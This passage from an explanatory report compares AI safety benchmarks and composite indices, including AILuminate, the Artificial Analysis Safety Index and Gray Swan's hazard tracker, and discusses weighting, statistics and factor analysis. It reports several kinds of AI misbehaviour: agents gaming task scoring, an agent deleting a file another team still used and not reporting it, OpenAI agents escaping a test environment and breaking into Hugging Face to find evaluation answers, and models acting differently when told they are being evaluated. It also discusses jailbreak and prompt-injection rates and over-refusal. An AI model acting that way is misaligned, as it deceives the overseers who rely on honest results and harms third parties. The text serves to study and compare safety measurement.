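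If a company's chatbot and the reference both fail on 2% of the prompts, the chatbot might get a grade of "Good". If small open models then improve and a new reference fails on only 0.5%, the same chatbot would fail four times as often as the reference, and its grade could fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Readers comparing grades from different years would therefore need to know the underlying percentages and whether the reference was still the same.

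Grading systems relative to one another makes sense because a failure rate depends on how hard the prompts are. If MLCommons used harder prompts, every system's failure rate might double while the ratios between systems stayed the same. A relative grade is therefore useful for choosing between chatbots, but much less useful for deciding whether any chatbot is safe enough to release, since the best available system may still fail too often. At a 2% failure rate, a service that received 100,000 prompts a month like those in the test would give 2,000 violating answers.

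Mistakes by the automated judges also affect relative grades, especially for the safest systems. Suppose the judges wrongly mark 1% of acceptable answers as violations. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5% then appears to fail on about 1.5% of prompts, and a reference with a true rate of 2% appears to fail on about 3%. The chatbot appears to fail about half as often as the reference, when it actually fails a quarter as often.

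The benchmark has grown more slowly than planned. TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reported that version 1.1 was released at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and that Chinese and Hindi were due later that year. In June 2026, MLCommons offered the benchmark in English and French and was still developing the other two. Its separate test for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, was at draft version 0.5. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, other groups are working on tests for AI agents and for systems that handle images as well as text.

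The jailbreak test measures how much a system's results worsen under attack. This is also a relative measure, so it needs to be read alongside the system's results without an attack. A system whose failure rate rises from 1% to 3% has worsened more than one whose rate rises from 10% to 11%, but it is still much safer.

AILuminate's grades count only violating answers. A chatbot that refused every request, including a request for a cake recipe, would have no violations.

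### What the Artificial Analysis Safety Index includes

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published an index on 1 December 2026 that penalises this kind of over-refusal. Its launch article, *Toward a safer future* (2026), describes the index as a composite of five evaluations. Four are public: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks.

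Artificial Analysis wants the index to help people choose models for their own purposes. It published the index alongside a taxonomy, developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies, that sorts risks to businesses into five broad areas. The index covers only a few of the risks the taxonomy gives as examples.

| Risk area | In the index | Left for later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Offensive cyber | Malicious use of tools, extraction of a model's safety policy |
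| Data protection | None | Disclosure of personal or training data, model theft |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Non-consensual sexual imagery |
| Human-AI interaction | None | Deception, manipulative design ("dark patterns"), flattery of the user |
| Bias | None | Profiling and marginalisation of people |

Artificial Analysis says it started with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and it left out data privacy because the right response depends heavily on context. A hospital's assistant, for example, may have to repeat a patient's address to a nurse but must not give it to a stranger.

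This is a reasonable way to start, because evaluators who disagree about the right answer can't agree on a score. But it doesn't explain why the index also leaves non-consensual sexual imagery for later, since few people would defend such imagery. Offensive cyber fits the criterion less well than child abuse does, because companies pay security researchers to attack the companies' own systems.

The omissions also limit what a buyer can conclude from the score. A bank could choose the highest-scoring model and find that it flatters customers, guesses their ethnicity or leaks their account details, because none of these affects the score. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched a tracker of AI hazards on the same day, however, publishes separate results on data protection, human-AI interaction and bias.

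Some requests in the areas that the index does cover are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, worked with the US government's centre for AI standards to build a test of 600 chemistry questions that could be asked for good or bad purposes. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A test made up of clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests would miss this problem.

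### Weighing refusal against over-refusal

A model can fail in two opposite ways, by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Artificial Analysis therefore measures the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, *r*, and the share of harmless requests that it answers, *c*. The score combines the two in what the company calls a refusal-weighted mean, which gives refusals priority because of the harms involved. For an arithmetic mean, the formula is:

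score = w × r + (1 − w) × c

Refusals get priority when *w*, the weight on refusal, is above one-half. As an illustration, the table applies a weight of two-thirds to five imaginary models. It also gives the weighted harmonic mean, 1 divided by (w/r + (1 − w)/c).

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 |
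| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Weak safeguards, rarely over-refuses | 55% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Strong safeguards, often over-refuses | 100% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Good at both | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the arithmetic mean, a model that refuses everything scores 0.67, almost the same as one that refuses 55% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones. The first model is useless, while the second is useful but also helps with almost half of the harmful requests.

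The harmonic mean gives zero to the model that refuses everything. It belongs to the same family as the means described earlier, with the power *p* set to −1, and it penalizes low scores more than the geometric mean does. But a model that refuses half of all harmless requests still gets 0.75 and scores higher than the model with weak safeguards. An evaluator who considers that much refusal unacceptable has to set a separate limit on over-refusal.

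This can be tried on real models with FORTRESS, one of the public tests that Artificial Analysis draws on. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, the test's leaderboard, experts wrote dangerous requests about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each one with a harmless request on a similar topic. For each dangerous request they also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains usable help. Three language models vote on those questions, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that a model refuses.

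*FORTRESS* (2025) gives both scores for four older models. The table shows them converted so that higher is better, then combined using three different weights on refusal. The risk score measures harmful content, not refusals, so it only approximates what Artificial Analysis measures.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Equal weights | Two-thirds on refusal | 80% on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
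| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 55.3 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 47.9 | 37.5 |
| Imaginary model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 80.0 |

OpenAI's o1 leads Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet when refusal has a weight of two-thirds (about 0.67), but Claude leads once the weight passes about 0.69. First place therefore depends on a small difference in weight that nobody could precisely justify. The imaginary model scores higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 at a weight of two-thirds, and almost as high as o1 at 0.8.

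Scale AI ranks models on the risk score alone and prints the over-refusal score beside it, which avoids having to combine the two. Over-refusal therefore has no weight in the ranking, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes ahead of o1 even though it refuses about a fifth of harmless requests. Readers can still see both scores and disagree with the ranking.

Refusing harmful requests has a weight of two-thirds, so a one-point gain there makes up for a two-point loss in answering harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how common each kind of request is. Suppose that a million requests to a chatbot include 1,000 harmful ones and 10,000 harmless ones that look harmful. A one-point gain then stops 10 harmful requests, and a two-point loss blocks 200 harmless ones. Blocking 20 harmless requests to stop one harmful one may be sensible if the harmful one is for help building a biological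 weapon, but it is harder to defend if the harmless ones are from people asking how to help a suicidal friend. The index includes both subjects, and a single weight can't account for this difference.

A stricter method scores each pair of requests together. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes such a measure in the NESSiE benchmark. A model succeeds only if it withholds forbidden information in one case and gives authorised information in the matching case. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero.

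The joint score can also separate models that have the same two rates. Suppose two models each refuse 70% of harmful requests and answer 70% of the matching harmless ones, so any mean of the two rates gives them the same score. If the first model always makes both mistakes on the same pairs, it handles 70% of pairs correctly. If the second never makes both mistakes on one pair, it handles only 40% correctly. The first can tell harmful from harmless on most topics, while the second often gives the same response to both.

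### Testing closed and open models under different conditions

The makers of closed models can protect them beyond training by running classifiers on their own servers. These are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets no such protection unless it adds some.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It says this simulates what a motivated actor could do with each model. Someone trying to misuse a closed model normally has to go through its maker, while someone with a copy of an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out.

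The index therefore compares a closed model plus its maker's safeguards with an open model on its own. If a closed model ranks higher, its training may be better, or its maker may have a good filter. The result can still be useful to a company that plans to use a model as Artificial Analysis tested it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told TechCrunch that a company hosting an open model itself needs to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in" (repeated in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). But a company that would add its own classifier can't tell from the score how safe the finished product would be.

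Ubicloud, a cloud company, uses nearly the opposite rule in its own comparison. It averages results from five equally weighted areas, including jailbreaks and data protection, and does not count a provider's input filter as model safety. If the provider blocks a prompt before the model sees it, Ubicloud leaves that prompt out of the calculation and reports it separately.

The way an evaluator counts blocked prompts can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful prompts to a closed model. The maker's filter blocks 60, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40 and answers 10. An open model without a filter refuses 80 of the 100. Artificial Analysis counts blocked prompts together with refusals, so the closed model would lead by 90% to 80%. Ubicloud leaves out blocked prompts, so the open model would lead by 80% to 75%.

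Ubicloud's rule doesn't cleanly compare the models either. The 40 prompts that got past the filter are probably the better disguised ones, so the closed model's test was harder than the open one's. To compare the models alone, an evaluator would have to send all 100 prompts to the closed model with its filter off, which only its maker can arrange.

The reason Artificial Analysis gives has a further problem, because a truly motivated actor could also retrain an open model until it stopped refusing. An index meant to account for such an actor would test open models after this retraining, and they might then score far worse. The present rule better fits an ordinary business that runs an open model without changing it. Artificial Analysis also ranks open-weight models separately, which avoids the problem because all the models in that ranking are tested under the same conditions.

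### One label for many kinds of score

AILuminate's grade depends on violations relative to a reference, while the Safety Index combines refusals with helpful answers. The Center for AI Safety describes a third composite, the Risk Index, in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. It averages six tests of high-risk behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, so a rise in score means the opposite of a rise on the Safety Index.

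Solanke's catalogue suggests that this confusion is common. It lists 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, and records how each one calculates its results. Solanke finds that benchmarks use familiar names for measures with different judges, combining rules and assumptions about the attacker. Three of them report a "safety score":

- NESSiE's score shows whether a model strictly avoids leaking forbidden information.
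- CASTLE's score gives equal weight to several parts of safety for a particular user.
- MedSafetyBench's score is a weighted measure of medical safety.

A model that scores 80 on one of these and 70 on another is not necessarily safer in the first respect, because the scores have no common scale. Solanke also finds that benchmarks publishing an overall score use several scoring rules. Some weight all parts equally, and others weight them by domain or difficulty. Still others rank systems on the most important part and use the next most important only to break ties. Some withhold credit from a model that cheats.

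The catalogue's well-chosen examples show that the label "safety score" can mislead, but not how often it does. Solanke acknowledges that a full count of repeated labels with different meanings would make the case stronger.

Evaluators share and maintain few safety benchmarks, which is a bigger problem than how many exist. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite an earlier count of 102 safety benchmarks, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. They responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models. In Solanke's larger catalogue of 195 benchmarks, only 7 qualify as popular, 165 are in English only, and 137 have stale code repositories. AILuminate and the Safety Index each run the same tests on every model, so the results within each index are comparable. That does not show whether different tests of refusal measure the same trait,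 which depends on how their results correlate.

### Training towards a published score

A public score gives developers a target, and the companies behind the taxonomy that accompanies the Safety Index also supply tools for reaching it. NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a suite developed with Microsoft and others, on the same day as the index. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the suite combines shared definitions of risk, evaluations and "targeted post-training", which is further training to change how a finished model behaves. *助力 AI 管控*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how users test a model, train it where it did badly and test it again.

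Scale AI, a partner in the project, gives a detailed example in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), which explains how the company trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open NVIDIA model, to do better on FORTRESS. The company first trained the model on examples of dangerous, borderline and harmless requests, and later trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. The table adds composites computed as before. The results are for the model with "thinking" on, so it works through problems before answering.

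| Stage | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Equal weights | Two-thirds on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| After the first stage | 20.8 | about 8 | 85.6 | 83.5 |
| After all stages | 15.3 | 12.5 | 86.1 | 85.6 |

The first stage was a clear improvement because it reduced risk without increasing refusals. The later stages cut the risk score by another 5.5 points but made the model refuse 4.5% more of the harmless requests. They raise the composite if refusal has a weight above 0.45 and lower it otherwise. A developer that wants to rank high on a refusal-weighted index therefore has a reason to continue past the first stage, even if its customers would prefer the model with fewer refusals.

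The result also depends heavily on whether thinking is on, a setting that users can change. With thinking off, the fully trained model had a risk score of 38.1, down from 56.4. A company that turned thinking off to save time or money would get a much riskier model than the headline figure of 15.3 suggests.

If a test shows that a model helps people build weapons, its developer ought to fix that, and training the model on similar problems isn't cheating in itself. But the model may learn the style of the test without learning the general rule. Scale wrote FORTRESS and also built the training examples, so the test and the examples could share habits of wording or ideas about what a dangerous request looks like, even if no prompt appears in both. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, and that a trustworthy test needs questions no model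 has seen.

Another of Scale's experiments gives some evidence that such training can carry over to areas it didn't cover. The company trained a second NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to decline requests to profile people, such as guessing which job applicants were born abroad. The share it declined rose from 8% to 59%. In two areas missing from the training data, tenant screening and enforcement, it declined 54%, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the tasks. Scale reports the training took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186.

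The small gap between 59% and 54% is encouraging because the model evidently learned more than a list of forbidden topics. But Scale also wrote the prompts for the two new areas, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to requests written by someone else. And when raising a score costs less than $200, an index publisher should expect many developers to try.

Comparing results on AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts is one way to check for this. If a system's failure rate dropped from 10% to 2% on the practice prompts but only to 7% on the hidden ones, most of the improvement would be specific to the practice set. But the hidden prompts are still single questions in a known format. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may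 not reveal how models behave in real situations. A stronger check would use prompts written by someone who had no part in the training, including conversations in which the user keeps pressing after a refusal.

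## Seventeen separate results: Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day as the Artificial Analysis index. Unlike the index, the tracker lists results from 17 benchmarks separately, and its front page gives no overall score or rank. Readers can look up a model to see its results or a benchmark to see how models compare.

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Gray Swan wants to collect independent results so that developers can agree on common standards and businesses can judge the risk of using a particular model.

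### What each result counts

Gray Swan sorts its measurements into nine risk areas and calls four of them catastrophic: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The other five, which include security and bias, closely match the taxonomy behind the Artificial Analysis index. The benchmarks include tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), dark patterns and ideological bias.

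The main results are percentages, and lower is better, but they count different things:

- Chemical and biological misuse: the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards.
- Reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly: the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.
- Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads: the probability of compromise across 15 attacks, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes it.

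The figures depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on indirect prompt injection, with 94.3%. It was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public attack contest in November 2026, but its figure there was only 11.4%, which is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. If each attempt independently has an 11.4% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts succeeds about 84% of the time. The contest and the benchmark use different attacks, so their figures needn't agree, but the difference in units could account for most of the gap.

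The chemical misuse result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a 1.4% chance per attempt. By the same arithmetic, that becomes about 51% for someone who tries 50 times. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

Gray Swan says it funds the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over the conclusions, UA.News reports, but it has an interest in some of the results. It developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and Nvidia's models appear in the tracker. On 2 December, Gray Swan also added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of its own line of models hardened against attack. Nvidia came last on prompt injection, which suggests that the partnership didn't get it a good result on that test.

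### What a single number would hide

In the reward hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. On indirect prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. The two Google results come from different models, so they don't show that Google's models in general resist hidden instructions but cheat at their tasks. Fakti.bg cites these figures, among others, as evidence that a model's performance can vary a lot with the type of test.

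But the two Google results come from different models, so they can't show that. The reward hacking rate also varies widely among Google's models, at 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

Comparing Astra with Argon gives better evidence. The seven models with the lowest reward hacking rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so if Argon was tested for reward hacking, it ranked eighth or lower. If Astra was also tested for prompt injection, each model beats the other on one benchmark. A company whose AI assistant reads emails from strangers would have good reason to look at prompt injection first, and an average of the two results would not show which model does better on it.

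Elsewhere a single number would hide very little. The front page gives the same three results for three of the newest models.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Astra dominates Sol, and Sol dominates Neon, so every weighted average of these three results puts the models in the same order.

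Combining all 17 results would be harder because many are missing. The tracker has reports on 78 models, but only 54 have results for chemical and biological misuse and only 20 for reward hacking. Astra has 16 results, Sol has 9, and Neon and Hydrogen have 8 each. Anyone computing a composite would have to fill these gaps or score models on different sets of tests. Showing the results separately leaves the gaps visible, but readers can compare two models only on tests for which both have results.

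Each of the 17 results is itself a summary. A rate of cheating, for example, measures how often agents cheat, not how much damage they do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. InternetUA gives a far more serious example of reward hacking, from outside the tracker. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A rate of cheating would count each of these as one bad run.

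CheatBench, another test of cheating, gives quite different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did best on this test from the Center for AI Safety, with a cheating rate of 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% and four OpenAI models did better. Any OpenAI model tested on CheatBench must have cheated at least 39% of the time, since Muse Spark came second.

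The two tests used different tasks and may have covered different versions of OpenAI's models. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, also told IT Brew that guardrail instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem. The 0.8% figure therefore applies only to Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, and Astra may cheat at a different rate in a company's own office.

### The case for more detail

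Burnell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that, as well as overall scores, researchers should report results broken down by the features of the problems and release the result for each test item. The breakdowns show where a system fails, and the item results let others check the analysis or try a different one without rerunning the test.

Neon's 8.0% for reward hacking is an average across 25 scenarios. The model could have cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or in 8% of the runs in every scenario. In the first case, a company could safely use Neon for work unlike those two scenarios. In the second, it would need to check for cheating everywhere.

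Gray Swan partly does what Burnell and colleagues want. It reports each benchmark separately and lets anyone reuse its charts and the data behind them under an open licence. But it keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the results harder to check. Fakti.bg quotes Nick Winter of Gray Swan as saying that the AI community needs credible evidence that people can verify and challenge.

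Gray Swan could publish each item's ID number, hazard type, attack method and result for every model, while keeping the item's wording secret. Outsiders could then work out how uncertain the scores are and whether two models fail on the same items. They would still have to rely on Gray Swan's judgement that the items were sensible.

### Readers set the weights instead

Even without an overall score, someone who uses the tracker to choose a model has to decide how much each result counts, and 17 results are a lot to keep in mind. Scale AI can sort the models on *FORTRESS* into four groups because that test has only two scores, each of which can be high or low, but the same method would produce 131,072 groups with 17 scores.

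Readers may deal with 17 separate results by focusing on one finding, as press coverage of the launch did. UA.News, InternetUA and Faisal all led with reward hacking, and Faisal describes the tracker as ranking models "on how often their agents cheat". One benchmark out of 17 therefore got most of the attention. iAfrica put the poor results of open-weight models in its headline instead. Artificial Analysis has to choose a formula, which others can criticise, but an editor can pick one result for a headline without explaining why.

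Developers can do the same in their advertising. OpenAI could truthfully claim the lowest rate of reward hacking, and Google the best resistance to prompt injection. Gray Swan offers press kits for individual benchmarks, which makes it easy to quote one result without the others.

Coming first on one benchmark may mean very little. Suppose ten developers each enter one model, the models are equally safe, and chance alone decides who comes first on each of 17 unrelated tests. Each developer then has an 83% chance of winning at least one:

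1 − 0.9^17 ≈ 0.83

Almost every company would have a good result to advertise. A buyer can guard against selective reporting by choosing the relevant benchmarks before looking at any results, and by asking the developer for an explanation if its announcement leaves any of them out.

### Differences that arise by chance

The same problem affects readers who search the results for differences in good faith. Researchers often call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If two models are equally safe on all 17 benchmarks and the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a reader who compares them all will find many differences that are due to chance.

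A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.3% for each of the 17. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. A buyer who decided beforehand to compare only two models, and only on prompt injection, doesn't need the correction.

Small gaps at the top of the reward hacking list deserve particular caution. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had one variant, Astra's 0.8% would be one cheating run out of 125. Sol's 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios presumably have more variants, but there were probably still very few cheating runs.

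If a model cheats in one run out of 125, the 95% confidence interval for its true cheating rate extends up to about 4.4%, even if the runs are independent. That is above the 4.1% that Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each recorded. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from the order of Astra and Sol, but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance.

A composite can be more precise than the separate results it combines. If 17 results have independent errors of the same size, the error in their average is about a quarter as large. But the average measures something broader than any single result does, so the extra precision helps only readers who want to know about that broader quantity.

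### How majority comparisons can run in a circle

One could try to rank models without choosing weights by placing one model above another if it did better on most benchmarks. Only the order of the models on each benchmark would matter, so there would be no need to compare points on different benchmarks.

The rule can fail with as few as three models and three benchmarks. The table gives failure rates for imaginary models X, Y and Z.

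| Benchmark | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Prompt injection, across 15 attacks | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Chemical misuse | 3% | 5% | 1% |

X beats Y on reward hacking and chemical misuse. Y beats Z on reward hacking and prompt injection. Z beats X on prompt injection and chemical misuse. Each model beats one of the others by two benchmarks to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so no model is safest under the rule.

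If every order of three models is equally likely on each of three benchmarks, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 5.6%, produce such a cycle. Cycles become more common with more models and less common when benchmarks tend to agree. Astra, Sol and Neon don't form a cycle on the three results above, because they rank in the same order on all three tests.

Averaging the ranks always produces an overall order, but on a tracker that keeps adding models, the order of two old ones could switch whenever new ones are added. Suppose X comes first and Y second on two benchmarks, while Y comes first and X second on a third. X has the better average rank. If two more models then finish between Y and X on the third benchmark, but behind both on the others, X's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while Y's remain 2, 2 and 1. Y now has the better average, although neither X nor Y has changed.

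### Arrow's theorem

These failures are examples of a general result. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), in a study of how a society can combine its members' preferences. Benchmarks take the place of voters here, and models take the place of candidates. In its standard form, the theorem concerns rules that turn the orders on separate benchmarks into one overall order, and it sets four conditions:

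- Every case: whatever orders the benchmarks produce, the rule gives a complete and consistent overall order. If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X must rank above Z.
- Unanimity: if every benchmark places X above Y, the overall order does too.
- Independence: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each benchmark orders those two, and not on any third model.
- No dictator: no single benchmark always decides the overall order regardless of the others.

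Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are at least three models and a finite number of benchmarks greater than one. Majority comparison fails the first condition because it can produce cycles. Averaging ranks fails independence. Ranking models by the reward hacking benchmark alone makes that benchmark a dictator. Ranking one model above another only when it dominates the other avoids these faults but leaves many pairs unranked.

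The theorem covers only rules that use the order of the models on each benchmark, so it doesn't prove that every overall score is useless. Benchmarks also give scores, which show how far apart the models are. If the scores share a common scale, an evaluator can average them. The average always gives a consistent order, respects unanimity and has no dictator. As long as the scale stays fixed, adding a third model can't change the order of the first two.

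The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with scores if each voter's scores have their own scale and there is no rule for comparing points across scales. For benchmarks, making that rule means setting weights.

The three imaginary models show how easily someone can do this without noticing. Their average failure rates are 21.7% for X, 6.3% for Y and 9.0% for Z, so Y ranks first. If the evaluator instead reported prompt injection per attack rather than across 15 attacks, the rates of 60%, 10% and 20% would become about 5.9%, 0.7% and 1.5%, assuming that attacks on a given model succeed independently and with equal probability. The averages would then be 3.6% for X, 3.2% for Y and 2.8% for Z, so Z would rank first.

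The models' behaviour and their order on each benchmark have not changed. Changing the scale changes the weights, as it does with min-max scaling. Gray Swan's results use both kinds of unit, so averaging them as published would give prompt injection extra weight simply because its figure covers 15 attacks.

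## Do safety benchmarks measure one thing? The item response study of 2026

Averaging several tests loses little information if they all measure the same trait. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines whether this is true of safety benchmarks. Two of its four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers ran 192 models on eight benchmarks and checked which results rose and fell together.

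| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Items used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
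| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String matching | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Program that measures similarity to reference answers | 817 |

In string matching, a program searches the answer for set phrases, typically like "I'm sorry, but I can't". Some models lacked a valid score on some items, so the researchers used only the 134 models with complete results to study how the benchmarks relate to each other.

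### How item response theory scores a model

A pass rate treats every item alike. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, also estimates how hard each item is and how sharply it separates test-takers. The study uses a version with two parameters per item:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. On most of these benchmarks, a model passes an item by refusing a harmful request, so "ability" means its tendency to refuse. An item's difficulty is how strong that tendency must be for a model to refuse half the time.

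Take a request with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. For a model with an ability of 0, the formula gives a refusal probability of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%. A model with an ability of 1 refuses 50% of the time, and one with an ability of 2 refuses 88% of the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the three probabilities would be 38%, 50% and 62%, so we would learn much less from the answer about which model is stricter. Discrimination varies about tenfold within every benchmark in the study, and a plain pass rate does not account for this.

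These estimates need many test-takers, and 192 is small by the standards of human testing. With few models, some items seem to discriminate well by luck. To check for this, the researchers split the models in half. The 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. The researchers then added statistical assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, which raised the figure to 68%.

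The formula also shows when a pattern of answers is unlikely, for example when a model passes hard items and fails easy ones. The researchers told some models that they were under evaluation and should be especially cautious, but only on their weakest type of harm. Their test flagged 90% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 10%. When the models were cautious on every item, it flagged only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one.

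### From eight results to three factors

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then calculated the correlations between the eight sets of results. A correlation of 1 means the differences between models match perfectly on two benchmarks, 0 means the results are unrelated, and −1 means a high result on one always goes with a low result on the other.

Factor analysis models these correlations using a few latent factors. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely its scores follow that factor. With one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.

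A single factor can't reproduce these results. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer correlate at 0.52, but the factor they define is almost unrelated to the one behind the main refusal tests. If refusal were the only factor, both benchmarks would have loadings near zero on it, so their correlation would also be near zero.

One factor explains 47% of the variance, meaning the differences between models across the eight benchmarks. Two factors explain 69% and three explain 77%. These percentages always rise as an analyst adds factors, so the researchers used three other checks:

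- RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures how far the observed correlations are from those the factors imply. Analysts usually want less than 0.06, and the one-factor model has 0.32.
- CFI (comparative fit index) measures how much better the factors fit than a model in which no benchmarks are correlated. The usual minimum is 0.95. Two factors reach 0.88 and three reach 0.97.
- Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding one in random data. One version keeps three factors and another keeps two.

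The evidence against a single factor is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. RMSEA stays at or above 0.06 for every number of factors the researchers tried. A three-factor model has 21 free loadings to fit only 28 correlations, so a high CFI isn't very hard to achieve.

The researchers also fitted the factors to 5,055 individual items and tested how well they predicted the answers of models left out of the fitting. A second factor improved the predictions greatly, a third improved them about half as much, and a fourth added little. But two factors scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers conclude that there are at least two abilities and that they cannot clearly decide between two and three.

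They name the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness: HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB are at one end and OR-Bench-Hard is at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.77 and −0.67.
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. This factor's correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01.
- Contextual harm: AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58. This factor's correlation with refusal strictness is 0.65.

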